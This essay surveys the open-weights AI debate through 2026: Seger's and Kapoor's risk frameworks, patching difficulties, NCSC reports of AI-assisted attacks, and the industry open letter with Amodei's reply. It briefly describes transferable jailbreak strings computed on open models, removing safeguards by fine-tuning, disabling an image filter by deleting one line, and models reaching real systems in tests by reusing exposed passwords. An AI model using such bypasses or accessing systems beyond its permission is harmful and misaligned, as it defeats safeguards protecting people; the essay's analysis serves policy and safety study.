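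Zuckerberg's prepared speech, *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), was milder than his exchange with Harris. He said that Meta's people were not "zealots" about openness and would reconsider it if AI came close to superintelligence. So he accepted an exception, as Seger does, but placed it much further in the future.

### Dangerous compared with what?

Three months after the episode, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for anyone who wants to show that open models make a particular harm worse:

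1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm people already cause without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could build new defences.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

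Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples and reached opposite conclusions. For one, the automated search for weaknesses in software, they judged the marginal risk to be low. Attackers had long had free tools for this, and defenders could use the same tools to find and fix the weaknesses first. They also knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models this way. They assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools, and that better models would not change the balance much.

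The other example was fake sexual images of real people. These also existed before open models, and a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them. But with an open image generator, someone can fine-tune a version that depicts a particular person and pass it on to people with no technical skill. The developer of a closed model can block such requests. Open models run on a laptop or even a phone, so nobody can realistically withdraw them, and Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable.

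They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete, including the treatment of cyberattacks in Seger's report. They stressed that an incomplete study can still be right. Some of them worked for organisations that publish open models, including Meta and EleutherAI, but their conclusion about fake images is unfavourable to those organisations.

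The evidence they cite on biological weapons favours Zuckerberg's view. Two studies from early 2024 found that a language model did not give people significantly better access to the information needed for an attack than the internet alone. Finding that information also may not be the hardest part of an attack.

How much danger open release adds still depends on what it is compared with. If a model merely repeats what is online, the internet is the right comparison. But a future model might guide a novice through laboratory work and explain why an experiment failed, which a web page can't do. It would then be more useful to compare open release with offering the same model through an API, though an API's safeguards also sometimes fail. Kapoor and colleagues say their method can't account for dangers nobody has thought of and doesn't weigh a release's risks against its benefits.

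### Why fixing a model is harder than fixing software

Publishing a model also helps people who protect against misuse. In his speech, Zuckerberg cited the record of open-source software, where many people look for flaws and share fixes. A publication's offence-defence balance is whether it helps attackers more than defenders.

Seger and colleagues assess this balance using factors from the researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. These are whether each side would have got the knowledge anyway, whether each side can use it, how many people will work on defences, whether good fixes exist, and how easily those fixes spread.

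Ordinary software does well on this list. Attackers find many of its weaknesses without help, programmers can usually fix them completely, and automatic updates deliver the fixes.

Faults in AI models are harder to fix. Nobody fully understands how a model works inside, so its developer may be unable to find the cause of a fault. Some faults, such as bias, come from the training data, and no one can remove all the bias. Others come from the way language models work. For example, they cannot reliably distinguish a user's request from an instruction hidden in a document.

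A fix also has to reach the people who use the model. A developer can update a model behind an API for every customer at once, but users who have downloaded a model must hear about the fix, install it, and perhaps repeat their own fine-tuning. Even with ordinary open-source software, developers who build on other people's code often don't install updates to it.

Some users will refuse a safety update to a model because it often removes an ability, whereas a software update usually makes a program work better. Seger and colleagues give the example of people who make nude art with an image generator and would lose that ability in the new version. Someone who makes child abuse images has an even stronger reason to keep the old version.

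Publishing one model can also make others easier to attack. Researchers used Llama 2 and another open model, Vicuna, to calculate strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard. The open models also helped defenders, since the researchers told those companies about the weakness.

Seger and colleagues tentatively conclude that openness favours attackers more in AI than in software. Their conclusion concerns flaws in the models themselves. When criminals use a model to attack something else, whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on the target. If the target is ordinary software, defenders can use the same model to find the weakness, and can often fix it completely. A new biological virus is harder to defend against, because nobody can make people immune by sending out an update.

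In late 2023, Seger and colleagues advised developers to assume that the next generation of models might be able to cause the most extreme harms. They cited a warning from Anthropic that models probably contributed little to biological misuse at the time, but that their contribution could become serious within two to three years, a period that has now passed.

### What Seger said later

In 2024, Seger thought people overstated how hard it is to undo a release. Kapoor and colleagues take a similar view, writing that a developer and the hosting sites can together stop new downloads but cannot revoke existing copies.

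In the interview with Hear This Idea, Seger also warned against relying on release rules alone. She said that weights will leak and that some day a developer will follow every rule, publish a model, and then discover it has a dangerous ability that nobody knew how to test for. She wanted governments and companies to work on other protections as well.

Seger thought that withholding weights mostly limits what the general public can do. Her interviewers pointed out that a hostile state might steal them, so withholding does little against such an attacker unless the company also has strong security. Withholding a model probably does the most good against people who are determined enough to do serious harm but could not break into an AI company.

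Luca, one of the interviewers, mentioned Ladish's work on removing safeguards and asked whether any protection would make a dangerous model safe to publish. Seger said no existing protection would. She said developers could check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, and hosting sites could look into the safety of the most popular models, but she called these half measures. She had more hope for technical ideas that were still far off, such as chips that run only models with certain safety features.

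Seger also predicted that the most capable models would stay closed and that open ones would follow after a delay, partly because developers can train a small model on a larger one's output, a technique called distillation. If so, any dangerous ability would appear in closed models before open ones.

### How far behind are open models?

The delay between closed models and comparable open-weight ones has become short. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the ChinaTechNews article *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). In *The Open Weight Revolution with Simon Willison* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison also wrote that it showed open-weight models could stand "toe-to-toe" with the best closed ones. These are observers' judgements. Closed developers have since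 released stronger models, and by December the best open-weight models were some months behind.

If Seger's prediction holds, then once a closed model can do something dangerous, hospitals, software companies and governments may have only months to prepare defences before people can download a model that does the same.

General ability is an imperfect guide to any single danger, though. A developer might build a model that matches the best closed models at programming but leave most of virology out of its training data. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss are some of the best evidence about a released model. Even after deliberate tampering, gpt-oss stayed below the company's threshold for serious biological danger. But it came out a year before Kimi K3 and was compared with older closed models, so its results are a poor guide to what K3 can do.

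### Which harms needed open weights?

Fake sexual images are the clearest case of open release adding danger. Many of the people who made them relied on models they could change and run privately. Seger and colleagues report that a user could switch off the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code.

Cyberattacks are harder to classify. In September 2026 Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders. But according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, no surge in attacks had followed that summer's advances in AI. Software makers had meanwhile been issuing patches at record rates.

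Two months later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It explained that attackers were combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Security teams originally built this kind of software to test their own defences. Attackers reportedly used one such program, Artex, against the European Commission.

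Some attackers ran open models, while others bought access to closed ones from illegal resellers, and the NCSC did not say how many did each. Without open weights, some of the first group would presumably have gone to the resellers. They would have paid more, and the developer might have noticed them and cut them off. So open models probably made the attacks cheaper and harder to stop, but nobody knows how many of the attacks depended on them.

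The NCSC added that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools let them do nothing a typical attacker couldn't already do. In 2023, people worried most about models that would give someone new abilities. The attacks of 2026 instead used familiar methods, which AI made faster, cheaper and more persistent. This is also a marginal risk, because an organisation that can withstand ten clumsy attempts a week may not be able to withstand a thousand.

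In other incidents, during the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Withholding the weights from the public would not have prevented these incidents, because the companies were running the tests themselves or with evaluators.

For biological weapons, the evidence still comes from tests rather than attacks. This is somewhat reassuring, but less so than it would be for fraud or hacking, where attempts are common and people can learn from small failures.

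### What governments have done

In 2023, a US executive order required the Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of open models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) first asked the public more than 50 questions, according to Stanford HAI, a research institute. The NTIA's July 2024 report recommended that the government monitor the risks but not restrict open weights for now.

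The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some of the duties it places on developers, unless the models are capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. This limit resembles Seger's exception for dangerous models, but the Act adds duties for the most capable models and does not forbid their release.

The American debate intensified again after Kimi K3, when reports suggested that some US officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The letter urges policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to give start-ups and researchers more computing power. Shepard (2026) noted in Fortune that the letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot.

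The letter started with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed, Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. OpenAI's absence was consistent with Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), which had described OpenAI and Anthropic as sharing a position two days earlier. By 27 July, Anthropic was the only major AI company that had not signed, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*. By 3 August, the letter had more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX.

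The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that altered versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". This argument is strongest for software security. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a closed developer can hardly tell a criminal looking for weaknesses from an engineer trying to fix them, so its filters may well block the engineer too.

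Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban" and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Amodei asked for three other measures:

- tighter controls on the supply of advanced chips to authoritarian governments
- a crackdown on "industrial-scale" distillation
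- mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed

Amodei rejected the idea that openness necessarily helps defenders. He feared that in biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defenders would need years to respond even if all went well.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models, and closed developers benefit when rules burden their open competitors. David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, was among the critics who warned that safety rules could entrench the largest companies.

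Amodei also opposes a ban, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about timing. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. Waiting for evidence of harm is reasonable when the damage is limited and repairable, as with many software flaws. It is a bad rule for pandemics, because the first evidence could be an outbreak that kills a great many people, and by then the model would already be on thousands of computers.

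The two camps overlap somewhat. On 28 July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace the most advanced AI development, Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development*. Amodei signed, and so did Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, which had signed the letter for open weights.

Mandatory testing would be hard to enforce across borders. A US law could stop American companies from using an untested Chinese model, but it could not stop Moonshot from publishing one, and criminals would download it regardless. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation might delay such a model, which would give defenders more time to prepare.
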